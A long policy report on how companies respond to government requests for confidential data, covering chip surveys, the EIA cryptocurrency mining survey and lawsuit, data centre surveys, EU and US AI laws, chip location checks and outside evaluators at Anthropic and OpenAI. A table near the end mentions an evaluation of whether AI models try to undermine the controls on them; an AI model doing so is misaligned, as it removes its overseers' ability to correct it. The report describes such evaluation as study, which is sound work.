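Samsung cited "contractual obligations" for leaving out its customers and said it had consulted the department, according to Bloomberg. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the Taiwanese ministry's insistence on customers' consent. Confidentiality contracts commonly allow a company to disclose what the law requires, but the questionnaire was voluntary. If contracts were the real obstacle, a compulsory order would have removed it, and better computer security at the department would have made no difference.

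Fear of a leak, unlike contracts with customers, explains why a company would be reluctant to reveal its own inventories or plans for new capacity. But the Korean source did not say how the data might get out, and neither hackers nor safer storage came up in the companies' reported objections. The companies may have worried less about a breach than about an official releasing the data or a copy reaching a competitor.

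Some of the concern was about what Washington itself would do with the data. The Japan Times (2021) reported worries in China that the United States could use information from TSMC and others to sanction Chinese companies. Kim Young-woo, an analyst at SK Securities, told Lee and Yang that giving the US government information on Chinese customers raised "geopolitical risks". A company could keep a Chinese customer's name off the website by marking its file confidential, but the name would still go to BIS, whose officials decide which Chinese companies can buy American technology.

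Grouping sales by industry dealt with all of these concerns, so the compromise doesn't show which mattered most. But companies could have put customer names in a confidential file and chose not to, so fear of publication was not the only reason they left the names out.

### The subsidy applications of 2023

Congress approved the chip subsidies in 2022, and in March 2023 the Commerce Department published guidance on the financial information it wanted from applicants. The department asked for forecasts for each new factory, in much more detail than in its 2021 questionnaire. KED Global's *Samsung, SK Hynix asked to swallow tough pill over US CHIPS Act* (2023) lists the requested figures, which include the number of wafers (the silicon discs on which companies make chips), utilisation rates, yields, prices, materials and labour costs. The yield is the share of chips that work, and a competitor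 who knows it can estimate what each usable chip costs to make.

Korean chipmakers objected immediately. *S.Korea, Taiwan chipmakers express concern about US subsidy criteria* (Lee and Blanchard, 2023) quotes one industry source as saying, "Experts will be able to tell our strategy at a glance." President Yoon Suk Yeol complained to the US trade representative about an "excessive level of information provision". TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said some of the subsidy conditions were unacceptable, though he did not say which.

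The demand was more flexible than some of the complaints suggest. The spreadsheet that caused much of the alarm was only an example, and applicants could use their own financial models, as the law firm Gibson Dunn's *CHIPS Act Update* (2023) explains. Companies could also start with a less detailed pre-application. A full application still needed projected cash flows, balance sheets and income statements, and scenarios showing what would happen if the main assumptions changed.

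In May, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the subsidy office, published a detailed security commitment, *Handling of Confidential Information*. It notes that the subsidy law bars the department from making applicants' information public, with a few exceptions, and exempts that information from freedom-of-information requests. Staff who disclose trade secrets without authority can go to prison. Only people who need an application for their work may see it, and outside consultants must sign nondisclosure agreements.

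This promise was much more credible than the one in 2021, but the subsidy office may still share data as needed with other agencies, including the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US spy agencies. That would do little to reassure a chipmaker worried about how Washington would use its data. NIST's statement also gives no date for deleting applications.

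Companies that took subsidies also had to share part of any profits that exceeded their projections by an agreed margin. A high forecast made it less likely that they would have to pay, but a low one might help show that they needed public money. Better security would not have changed either incentive. One industry official objected to profit sharing on financial grounds, not over secrecy, telling KED Global that it was "essentially taking away what they give".

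The companies applied for subsidies despite their objections. Samsung, SK Hynix and the US memory maker Micron all secured them, according to the research firm TrendForce. Micron's final award, in December 2024, was $6.165 billion. The companies must have supplied enough financial information to satisfy the department, although outsiders can't tell how candid it was. They had a stronger promise of confidentiality than in 2021 and far more to lose by refusing, so it's impossible to say how much the promise contributed to their cooperation. The money was probably the main reason they cooperated, because companies kept objecting after the statutory ban on publication took effect.

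### The memory shortage of 2026

Chip shortages returned when demand from AI data centres outran the supply of memory. In January 2026, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were asking buyers to disclose their end customers and order volumes to make sure that the demand was real, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026). Raimondo had wanted much the same information from chipmakers, for a similar reason. A memory maker can refuse to sell to a buyer that won't answer, which in a shortage is a far more immediate threat than a law the government may never use to enforce its survey.

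The US government also tied information to export licences, which companies wanted. The House Select Committee on China's *Letter to the Department of Commerce on DRAM Shortages and Export Licensing* (2026) describes the revised export policy of January 2026, under which sellers of advanced AI chips have to certify that US customers come first. A company that declines puts its export licence at risk. The certification may be less informative than a list of customers, but it is much harder for a company to withhold.

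The industry's own lobbying that year focused on the memory market. In July, SEMI, an association whose members include the three big memory makers, wrote to the Trump administration to oppose interventions in memory prices or production capacity. It asked instead for tax relief to make consumer electronics cheaper, and it defended long-term purchase contracts (Deutscher, 2026, *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions*). SEMI also gave the government a forecast that memory capacity would grow by 19 percent a year. Expansion plans had been among the sensitive subjects in 2021, but an industry-wide figure reveals little about any one company, and this one supported SEMI's case against intervention.

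## US energy surveys of cryptocurrency mines and data centres

In 2021, the Commerce Department only threatened to compel chipmakers to answer its questions, but in January 2024 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) ordered 82 cryptocurrency mining companies to report on their sites every month. It told them it could publish most of their answers. An industry association and one of the miners sued, and five weeks after getting approval for the survey, EIA agreed to destroy every answer it had received. EIA has since turned to data centres in general, and in November 2026 it proposed an annual survey with a much stronger promise of confidentiality.

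EIA is the Department of Energy's statistical agency and has no role in regulating AI. But both surveys resemble a compute registry more closely than most energy statistics do. In both, EIA asks how much power large computing sites draw, and in the first it also asked for their exact location and computing capacity.

### The emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that make trillions of guesses a second at a numerical puzzle. The first miner to solve it adds the next batch of transactions to the currency's public ledger and earns new coins. EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) estimates that mining uses between 0.6 and 2.3 percent of US electricity. The range is wide because EIA had to work from public sources.

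A federal agency that wants to send companies a new form normally has to give the public 60 days to comment and then get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Paperwork Reduction Act lets an agency skip the comment period if the delay would probably cause public harm. EIA asked for emergency approval on 24 January 2024, citing the strain that fast-growing mines could put on the grid, and OMB granted it two days later.

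The Energy Mag's *What the US Wants to Know Exactly in the Bitcoin Mining Survey* (2024) lists what EIA asked about each site:

- its street address and geographic coordinates
- its total electricity use and the share that went to mining
- its electricity provider and its five largest energy suppliers
- the number of mining machines, their average age and the age of the newest
- the machines' electric load and hash rate, which is the number of guesses they make per second

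Hash rate measures computing capacity, so the form covered location, capacity and ownership, three of the main fields in a compute registry.

A company that failed to respond faced a civil penalty of up to $12,937 a day for each violation, and EIA could also ask a court to order the company to respond. The maximum fine under the quarterly AI reporting requirement proposed later that year was $10,000.

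EIA promised to protect only the names of the company's contact person and that person's supervisor, and any electricity bills the company attached. It told companies on the form that everything else was public information and "may be publicly released in company identifiable form". EIA's *Supporting Statement*, which it wrote to get the survey approved, adds that other federal agencies could obtain the answers and use them for regulation or law enforcement. It also says that EIA did not expect to ask any sensitive questions.

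EIA planned to publish mostly totals and averages, and would consider releasing a single site's electricity use and location only where it found mining highly concentrated. It could have promised to keep the other answers confidential with almost no change to these plans.

### What the miners said they would lose

The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, sued on 22 February, the day before the first answers were due, together with Riot Platforms, a listed company that mines bitcoin in Rockdale, Texas. Their *Verified Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024) argues that competitors could combine the machine data with a site's electricity use to "reverse engineer a company's mining operation".

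This is plausible. Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts (MW) and makes 4 million trillion guesses a second. A rival could calculate that it uses 25 joules per trillion guesses, and infer roughly how modern its machines are. Electricity is one of a miner's largest costs, so if the rival also knew the site's power suppliers and had a rough idea of their prices, it could estimate how far the price of bitcoin would have to fall before the site lost money.

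The claim of secrecy is weak for the mines' locations and stronger for the age of their machines and the names of their suppliers. EIA's *Supporting Statement* on its statistical methods says that the 25 largest miners, which had about 95 percent of the capacity EIA had identified, would probably answer because they already described their operations on websites and in presentations. Riot's complaint gives the location of its mine and cites one of the company's published production updates.

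In their complaint, the miners worried about how the government would use the data. They objected to its possible use in law enforcement and quoted a 2022 White House statement that the administration might explore ways to limit or eliminate energy-intensive mining. They also described the emergency as a response to pressure from Senator Elizabeth Warren and other critics of the industry. The complaint does not mention hackers, who were hardly relevant when the agency itself could publish the answers.

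Workload is a poor explanation for the lawsuit. EIA had estimated that each monthly form would take half an hour, but Riot reported that it had already spent more than 40 hours on the first. At EIA's rate of $87.36 an hour, 40 hours cost about $3,500, which is trivial for a listed company and much less than a federal lawsuit usually costs.

The miners were also willing to register with a government they trusted more. A 2023 Texas law requires mines above 75 MW to register with ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, and to share certain data with it. According to the complaint, the legislature passed that law "in partnership with the mining community". ERCOT pays miners to switch off when electricity is scarce, so they had a commercial reason to cooperate with it that they lacked with a federal administration that had talked about restricting them.

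### The court order and the settlement

The miners' legal case rested mainly on procedure. They argued that there was no real emergency, and that EIA had neither consulted the public nor published the required notice beforehand. OMB had also approved the survey for 189 days, although the Paperwork Reduction Act allows a maximum of 180 days and OMB's own regulations allow only 90. The miners also objected to the type of information requested, claiming that EIA's power to demand data on energy consumption did not extend to proprietary details.

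On the day of the first deadline, EIA told the court that it would not penalise anyone for failing to respond before 25 March, and that until then it would not share any answers it received. The judge was "not satisfied with a mere declaration", because EIA's promise did not bind the other government defendants and the miners would have had no way to enforce it. A cautious firm would judge a security commitment in much the same way.

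In the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas barred EIA from collecting the data for 14 days and told it to isolate any answers it already had. The miners had claimed three kinds of irreparable harm: the cost of compliance, the threat of prosecution and the disclosure of proprietary information. The judge discussed the first two but listed the third without discussing it. He called EIA's estimate that the survey would take half an hour to answer "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading". He found that the facts fell far short of justifying an emergency, and that this alone showed the miners were likely to win.

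EIA withdrew the survey three days later. The *Notice of Agreement* (2024) between the Texas Blockchain Council, Riot Platforms and the Department of Energy required EIA to destroy all answers, including any that arrived later, and to keep them confidential until then. EIA also agreed to start again with a new notice and 60 days for comments. The government paid the miners $2,199.45 for legal costs and admitted no wrongdoing. EIA could still run a mandatory survey of miners through the normal procedure, though the miners could challenge it.

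EIA's use of the emergency procedure decided the case. Even if EIA had promised complete confidentiality, the judge could have issued the same order for the same two reasons. The miners would have lacked most of their legal arguments if EIA had followed the normal procedure, even if it had kept its right to publish. Confidentiality mattered more to the remedy, since the miners sought and obtained the destruction of the data.

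It may also have been one of the main reasons they sued. Lee Bratcher, the council's president, later objected to the government "demanding—and promising to publish—sensitive business information", according to Disruption Banking's *The U.S. Department of Energy and Energy Information Administration Agree to Discontinue* (2024). But he also accused the administration of attacking the industry for political purposes, a complaint that a confidentiality clause would not have resolved. Fortune (2024) quotes the EIA as hoping to work with miners "much in the same way we do with other industries".

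Miners learned from the settlement that they can benefit from delaying their response. Companies that filed on time spent hours on a form that EIA then had to destroy, while those that had not filed lost nothing. Neither the order nor the settlement gives the number of companies that had filed.

Later in 2024, EIA held a public session on a new mandatory survey of miners. Inside Climate News' *US Government Launches New Attempt to Gather Data on Electricity Usage* reports that mining companies wanted the survey to cover all data centres. An executive at the mining company Marathon Digital warned that the industry would be sceptical if EIA left out traditional data centres. This suggests that miners resented being singled out, which has little to do with secrecy. Margot Paez, a doctoral student at Georgia Tech who studied bitcoin, told EIA that companies might feel more comfortable giving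 their data to academics than to the government.

### From voluntary pilots to a national data centre survey

EIA had already tried to collect data from data centres through its survey of commercial buildings. In its paperwork for the mining survey, it called asking the sites to answer voluntarily "an ineffective survey approach". It gave no response rate for that approach, but said comparable business surveys had response rates of over 95 percent. It planned to email miners that did not respond, citing the penalties, and then to send letters to their managers.

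On 25 March 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) launched three voluntary pilot studies, using web forms in Texas and Washington state and interviews in and around Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It identified 196 companies with data centres in those areas and asked each to report on at least one site. The questions covered energy sources, electricity use, site characteristics, servers and cooling. A company with ten sites could satisfy the request by reporting on one, so the studies could have missed most of the companies' capacity even if every company responded.

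EIA (2026) told Senator Warren in a letter that the pilots had to be voluntary under the type of approval it was using. It asked for the first answers by May and expected to finish a second round in at least three more states by the end of September. It would then develop a mandatory survey through the normal comment procedure. Tristan Abbey, who has run EIA since September 2025, told Kearney of Reuters that the pilots would build up a "patchwork quilt" of information before a main survey. This caution is understandable after the lawsuit, since each step gives opponents less to attack in court.

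EIA proposed the national survey on 27 November 2026. It would cover every data centre whose computing equipment is designed for at least 1 MW, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The table compares the proposed survey with the survey of cryptocurrency miners.

| | Cryptocurrency survey, 2024 | Proposed data centre survey, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 82 companies with about 150 sites | About 1,400 |
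| Frequency | Monthly | Annual |
| EIA's estimate of time per form | 30 minutes | About 8.7 hours |
| Public comment before the start | None | 60 days |
| Publication | Most answers could appear under the company's name | Totals and averages only |
| Obligation | Mandatory, with penalties of up to $12,937 a day | Not stated in the notice |

The promise of confidentiality is based on the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. An agency that collects information for statistical purposes under a pledge of confidentiality may not use it to regulate or prosecute the company that supplied it, unless the company consents. An employee who willfully discloses the information faces up to five years in prison. The Act therefore addresses the miners' two main fears, that their data will be published and that it will be used against them. Congress could still use the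 totals to write stricter rules for the whole industry.

A site at the proposed threshold is far smaller than the clusters the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to know about. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second would have taken roughly 100,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024, which would draw well over 100 MW. EIA would therefore learn the energy use of nearly every site that could matter for AI, but it would have to guess from power demand and server data which of them hold AI chips.

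It is still unclear whether companies will have to answer. EIA told Senator Elizabeth Warren that it planned a mandatory survey, and her office points out that the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974, which EIA used against the miners, lets it demand data from major energy users. But the notice does not say that responses are compulsory. As of late November, Voltgrid News could find no published results or response rates from the pilots. Operators and their associations have until 26 January 2027 to comment.

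There is not yet a clear comparison of voluntary and compelled answers. EIA found voluntary participation inadequate, and its one attempt to compel answers from a computing industry ended before it could measure the response. The first round of European data centre reports showed that compulsion does not guarantee answers either. If EIA makes the new survey mandatory and most companies answer, the reason could be the penalties, the promise of confidentiality, the annual schedule or the chance to comment first, because EIA changed nearly all of these at once.

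### Checking answers against utilities' records

EIA already collects data from the companies that supply the electricity, an advantage the Commerce Department lacked when it questioned chipmakers. It runs ten surveys of firms that produce, deliver and sell power (EIA 2025). Utilities report their annual sales to homes, businesses and industry on Form 861. Another form covers the output of individual power plants, and a third covers hourly supply and demand on the grid.

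EIA used such records to study miners before it sent them any questions. It identified 137 mining sites and calculated the maximum electricity use of 101 of them, according to EUCI's *Facing a growing crypto-mining sector, the U.S. to require reports*. It also examined five small power plants where mining had taken place and found that their output had doubled between 2016 and 2022. The American Public Power Association reports that EIA put the mining sites' combined capacity at 10,275 MW and their use at about 70 terawatt-hours a year. At full capacity they would have used about 90 terawatt-hours, so EIA was assuming that they ran at a little under 80 percent, which only the operators or their utilities could have confirmed.

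A utility's records can confirm a site's address and how much power it bought, but not how old the machines are or how much of a mixed site's electricity goes to mining. EIA could have caught some false hash rates, because machines on the market can make only so many guesses per joule, but it would have missed modest exaggerations. Miners considered the machine data especially sensitive, so here too the secret information was hard for outsiders to check.

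Sites that generate their own power are harder to check, because that electricity never passes through a utility's meter. EIA asked about on-site generation in the 2026 pilots, and its surveys of power plants may cover the larger generators.

Form 861 has also been too coarse for checking individual sites, because it adds up sales by type of customer. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, reports that on 1 December Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which requires EIA to add computing sites to the form. It also reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a proposal for utilities to list customers that use 50 MW or more in a register of large loads.

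A data centre would then gain little by leaving its electricity use blank, because its utility would have reported the figure or something close to it. The utility would also have less reason than the operator to keep the figure secret. But even if EIA protected operators' own answers perfectly, they would have to trust whatever confidentiality rules applied to the utility's report.

Texas may soon provide a better test of what operators fear. KWBU's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that in December 2026 ERCOT, the grid operator, asked data centre developers for permission to publish their answers to an audit the governor had ordered earlier that year. The developers have already given ERCOT these answers, so any that refuse will be objecting to publication rather than to reporting.

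## Confidentiality terms in AI laws and bills of 2025 and 2026

EIA had told cryptocurrency miners that it could publish most of their answers. Lawmakers writing rules for AI developers in 2025 and 2026 made firmer promises of confidentiality. The EU's AI Act obliges officials to secure what firms send them, and California exempts the most sensitive reports from public-records requests. But these laws cover models and accidents, not the location and capacity of clusters, so officials collect much less than they would for a compute registry. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside evaluators examine some of their most sensitive information inside the company, which can then remove confidential details from what the evaluators publish.

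### Notifying the European Commission of a large model

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The threshold in the US proposal of 2024 was ten times as high.

Developers set aside computing power well before a large training run, so they usually know in advance that they will cross the threshold. A notification can therefore reveal a plan that rivals don't know about, but it contains little else. The developer has to show that the model meets the threshold, and may argue that the model is not especially risky despite its size. The developer doesn't have to say where the cluster is or who owns it.

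The Act also requires developers to record the computing power, training time and energy that went into each model. Developers keep these records and hand them over if the Commission's AI Office asks, so a data breach at the Office would expose only the records it had already requested.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The fines also cover incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests, so minimal reporting is riskier than it would have been under the US proposal. A missing notification could still go unnoticed, especially if the firm never releases the model.

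Some firms have looked for other ways to reduce their duties under the Act. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes firms dividing development among several companies, or separating it from sales, to obscure who counts as the provider. This has limited effect because duties under the Act depend on who actually controls the system.

The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. Readers can't calculate a compliance rate from the list because it leaves out any model the Commission doesn't know about.

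### What officials have to do with the data

The EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. They must protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. The article's second paragraph, which myctrl.tools' *Article 78.2* reproduces, requires authorities to request only "strictly necessary" data, protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it.

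On paper, the AI Act's confidentiality commitment is stronger than the one in the EU's data centre regulation, which has no deletion date. It is also more complete than section 705 of the US Defense Production Act, which punishes officials for deliberate disclosure but sets no rules for how they store information. The AI Act addresses both breaches and lawful disclosure, and its limit on what authorities may request reduces the damage from either.

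Under this wording, however, the authorities decide what security is adequate and when they no longer need a file, so a developer can't tell in advance how long they will keep its training figures. They may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. Article 78 does not stop the Commission from using a developer's candid answer as evidence for a fine.

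Unlike the data centre clause, Article 78 does not automatically make everything a firm submits confidential, so officials may have to judge which parts of a file deserve protection. According to Oxford Law Blogs, firms may also abuse the protection by claiming that even basic functions of a system are proprietary, which would obstruct the Act's transparency rules. American chemical companies made far more confidentiality claims once they no longer had to justify them up front.

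The European Commission's *Recital 167*, from the Act's explanatory introduction, says the purpose of confidentiality is "trustful and constructive cooperation" between European and national authorities. It does not say that confidentiality will lead firms to report more fully.

### The Code of Practice: full reports for officials, shorter ones for the public

In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Developers who sign its chapter on safety and security agree to send the AI Office their overall safety framework and a risk report for each model above the threshold. They may not redact the risk report unless a national security law requires it. They can send it through a public link or a sufficiently secure channel chosen by the AI Office.

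Developers have to publish only summaries, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, so they can't justify redacting the AI Office's copy by saying that competitors might read it. The national security exception could matter to American laboratories, because their own government's rules might determine what European officials see.

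Exposure of trade secrets was one of several industry complaints about the code. In a July 2025 statement announcing that Google would sign, Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, warned that "requirements that expose trade secrets" could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. He also raised concerns about copyright and slow approvals. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act.

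Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security. It called the copyright provisions overreach and said other parts of the code would harm innovation. The chapter it signed requires unredacted risk reports, which suggests that a leak from the AI Office was not its main worry. This is weak evidence, though, because xAI also rejected the transparency chapter, which covers records of training and computing power. The Act still requires xAI to keep those records.

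### California's SB 53

State lawmakers in the United States turned to disclosure after a more ambitious Californian bill, SB 1047, failed in 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that later bills in California, New York and Michigan emphasize liability less and would all require major developers to publish their safety and security protocols. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a wider consensus on publishing such frameworks. Because much of the required information is public from the start, states hold fairly small confidential files.

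California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of the models.

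These summaries are the most sensitive reports, since they may describe models the public does not know about. They are due every three months unless the developer tells the office it will follow another reasonable schedule. American trade associations spent much of their effort in 2024 arguing against quarterly reports to BIS, and SB 53 largely avoids that dispute. But SB 53 also makes minimal reporting easy, because the developer decides what the summary includes and can choose how often to send it.

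SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from the California Public Records Act. California's Office of Emergency Services must also protect the summaries from unauthorised access and restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. It can share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. A developer therefore has to trust these recipients as well as the office. The law sets no date for deleting the reports.

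Developers can redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must explain what kind of information they redacted and why, as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted original for five years. A thief would have to break into the developer's own systems to read it. A false claim of secrecy is riskier because the original will still exist if the attorney general later investigates. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

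The state may not receive many reports. In California, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a laboratory that lost its weights to a foreign intelligence service might have nothing to report under this part of the definition. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the Californian and New York laws with a federal draft, notes that the draft would not require an incident to cause actual harm.

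From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined incident data. This will be the first official information on how many reports developers file. If there are only two or three incidents in a year, readers may still be able to identify the developers, since few companies train models this large. The summary also won't include incidents that developers fail to report.

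### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027, so developers have not yet had to file anything. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A report written that quickly may describe a weakness the developer has not yet repaired, which would be particularly useful to a hacker. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

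New York's RAISE Act, like California's law, lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish. The state's general freedom-of-information law also lets agencies withhold trade secrets, and other commercial information whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position. This injury test resembles one the US Supreme Court dropped for federal agencies in 2019. The RAISE Act's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

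The table compares the two laws that already apply.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What officials receive | Notice of models above 10²⁵ operations; records on request | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use |
| Requests from the public | Officials must protect confidential business information | Reports and summaries are exempt |
| Security | Adequate and effective cybersecurity | Restricted access to internal-use summaries |
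| Deletion | When officials no longer need the data | No date |
| Maximum penalty for a developer | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| Planned public information | List of models with systemic risk | Annual summary of incidents from January 2027 |

Large laboratories did not treat confidentiality as the decisive issue in California. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law. OpenAI asked the governor to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This arrangement would have reduced duplicate work and the number of copies of sensitive information, but OpenAI argued mainly for consistent rules.

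### The bills in Congress

The debate over federal AI legislation has mostly been about whether it should override state laws. The Great American AI Act, a 2026 discussion draft, could have overridden several state laws on AI developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought the override would make it do more harm than good.

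Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced the bill on 23 July. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill, says it would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. The July version would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, but Trahan has since revised it.

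Two features of the earlier draft could have affected what government files contain. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, which would exclude a start-up with little income even if it trained a very large model. The draft also counted some incidents that had caused no harm. Reports of near misses would help officials prevent accidents, but a hacker who obtained one could learn where a developer's defences had almost failed.

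Federal law already gives firms some protection. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison. Neither law specifies how an agency must store an AI developer's reports, when it must delete them or whether it may use them against the developer.

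Two rival proposals would give officials access to AI companies' secrets. In December 2026, the newsletter Transformer reported that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, while the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Under the MONITOR Act, officials would need to examine a model while information about it was still commercially valuable. The SAFE AI Act could leave more of the records with the company, but the evaluators would still learn what they contained.

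All three proposals would let the government block dangerous models. A developer's candid report could therefore lead the government to block its model, even if nobody outside the government read the report. None of the proposals is law, so no developer has filed a report under them, and how developers would respond is unknown.

Some supporters want independent organisations to do much of the checking. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, welcomed the FRONTIER Act and called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers". Competition might improve the checks, but it would also spread developers' secrets among more organisations. A statute that restricts only government employees would not be enough to protect those secrets.

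### Location checks on AI chips

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would create something closer to a compute registry. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, export-controlled AI chips would need a way to verify their location. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved to an unauthorised place or tampered with. The Commerce Department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user.

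One way to check a location is the signal timing that the Future of Life Institute recommended to BIS in 2024. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that identifies the chip and sends it back. The message can't travel faster than light, so the chip's distance *d* from the computer can be no more than

d ≤ c·t / 2

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time for the round trip. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third more slowly, which brings the realistic limit down to about 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply and make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without moving the key to another machine.

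Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, objects to building government controls into them. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that back doors and kill switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He compared them to the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device of the 1990s that gave officials a way to read users' messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and users disliked the idea of built-in government access.

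The fear that a chip's tracking feature will have a security flaw is different from the fear that hackers will copy a government register. A stolen register shows where chips were when their owners last reported, and an agency can limit the damage by storing less or deleting old entries. A flaw in a tracking feature could let an attacker interfere with the chips themselves, even if the government kept no register. It might also affect every customer with that model of chip, and a hardware flaw could be impossible to repair.

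The two fears also call for different safeguards. Offline storage and a ban on publication protect a register but don't make a badly designed chip any safer. Customers worried about the chip would want tests by outside experts and assurance that the feature can't switch the chip off or read their data. The bill directed the department to prioritise confidentiality when developing further security mechanisms, but that is only a general aim.

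Reber's argument is much stronger against a kill switch than against a location check. A chip can sign a message without giving anyone control over the work it is doing, although any extra function creates some risk. Nvidia itself announced optional software in December 2025 that lets data centre operators monitor their chips, including where they are, so it does not consider every form of location data unsafe. But it wants customers to remain in control, and stressed that they would choose whether to install the software.

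Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose a compulsory feature. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. It could lose sales over even a secure location check if foreign customers believed that Washington could use the check for something else. Nvidia would therefore have grounds to resist the bill whether or not it expected hackers to find a flaw.

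### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". A compute registry would collect much of this information. Anthropic has instead given staff from METR "employee-like" access so they can examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

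METR had already worked with several developers on less intensive terms. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR received access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. It wrote a confidential report for each developer, and the developers then approved which private information METR could include in the public version.

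The first results of the closer access appeared on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold secrets that might help rival developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

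Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning without it. METR and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, so another expert with the same figures might have reached a different conclusion.

Despite the redactions, METR's published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disagreed with Anthropic in part. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

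### OpenAI's more restricted pilots

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo and Transluce have explained their terms in the most detail.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks, from early December |
| Subject | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
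| What OpenAI can redact | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limit on publication | Findings from conversations with staff need confirmation | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator can disclose | How redactions affected its conclusions | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

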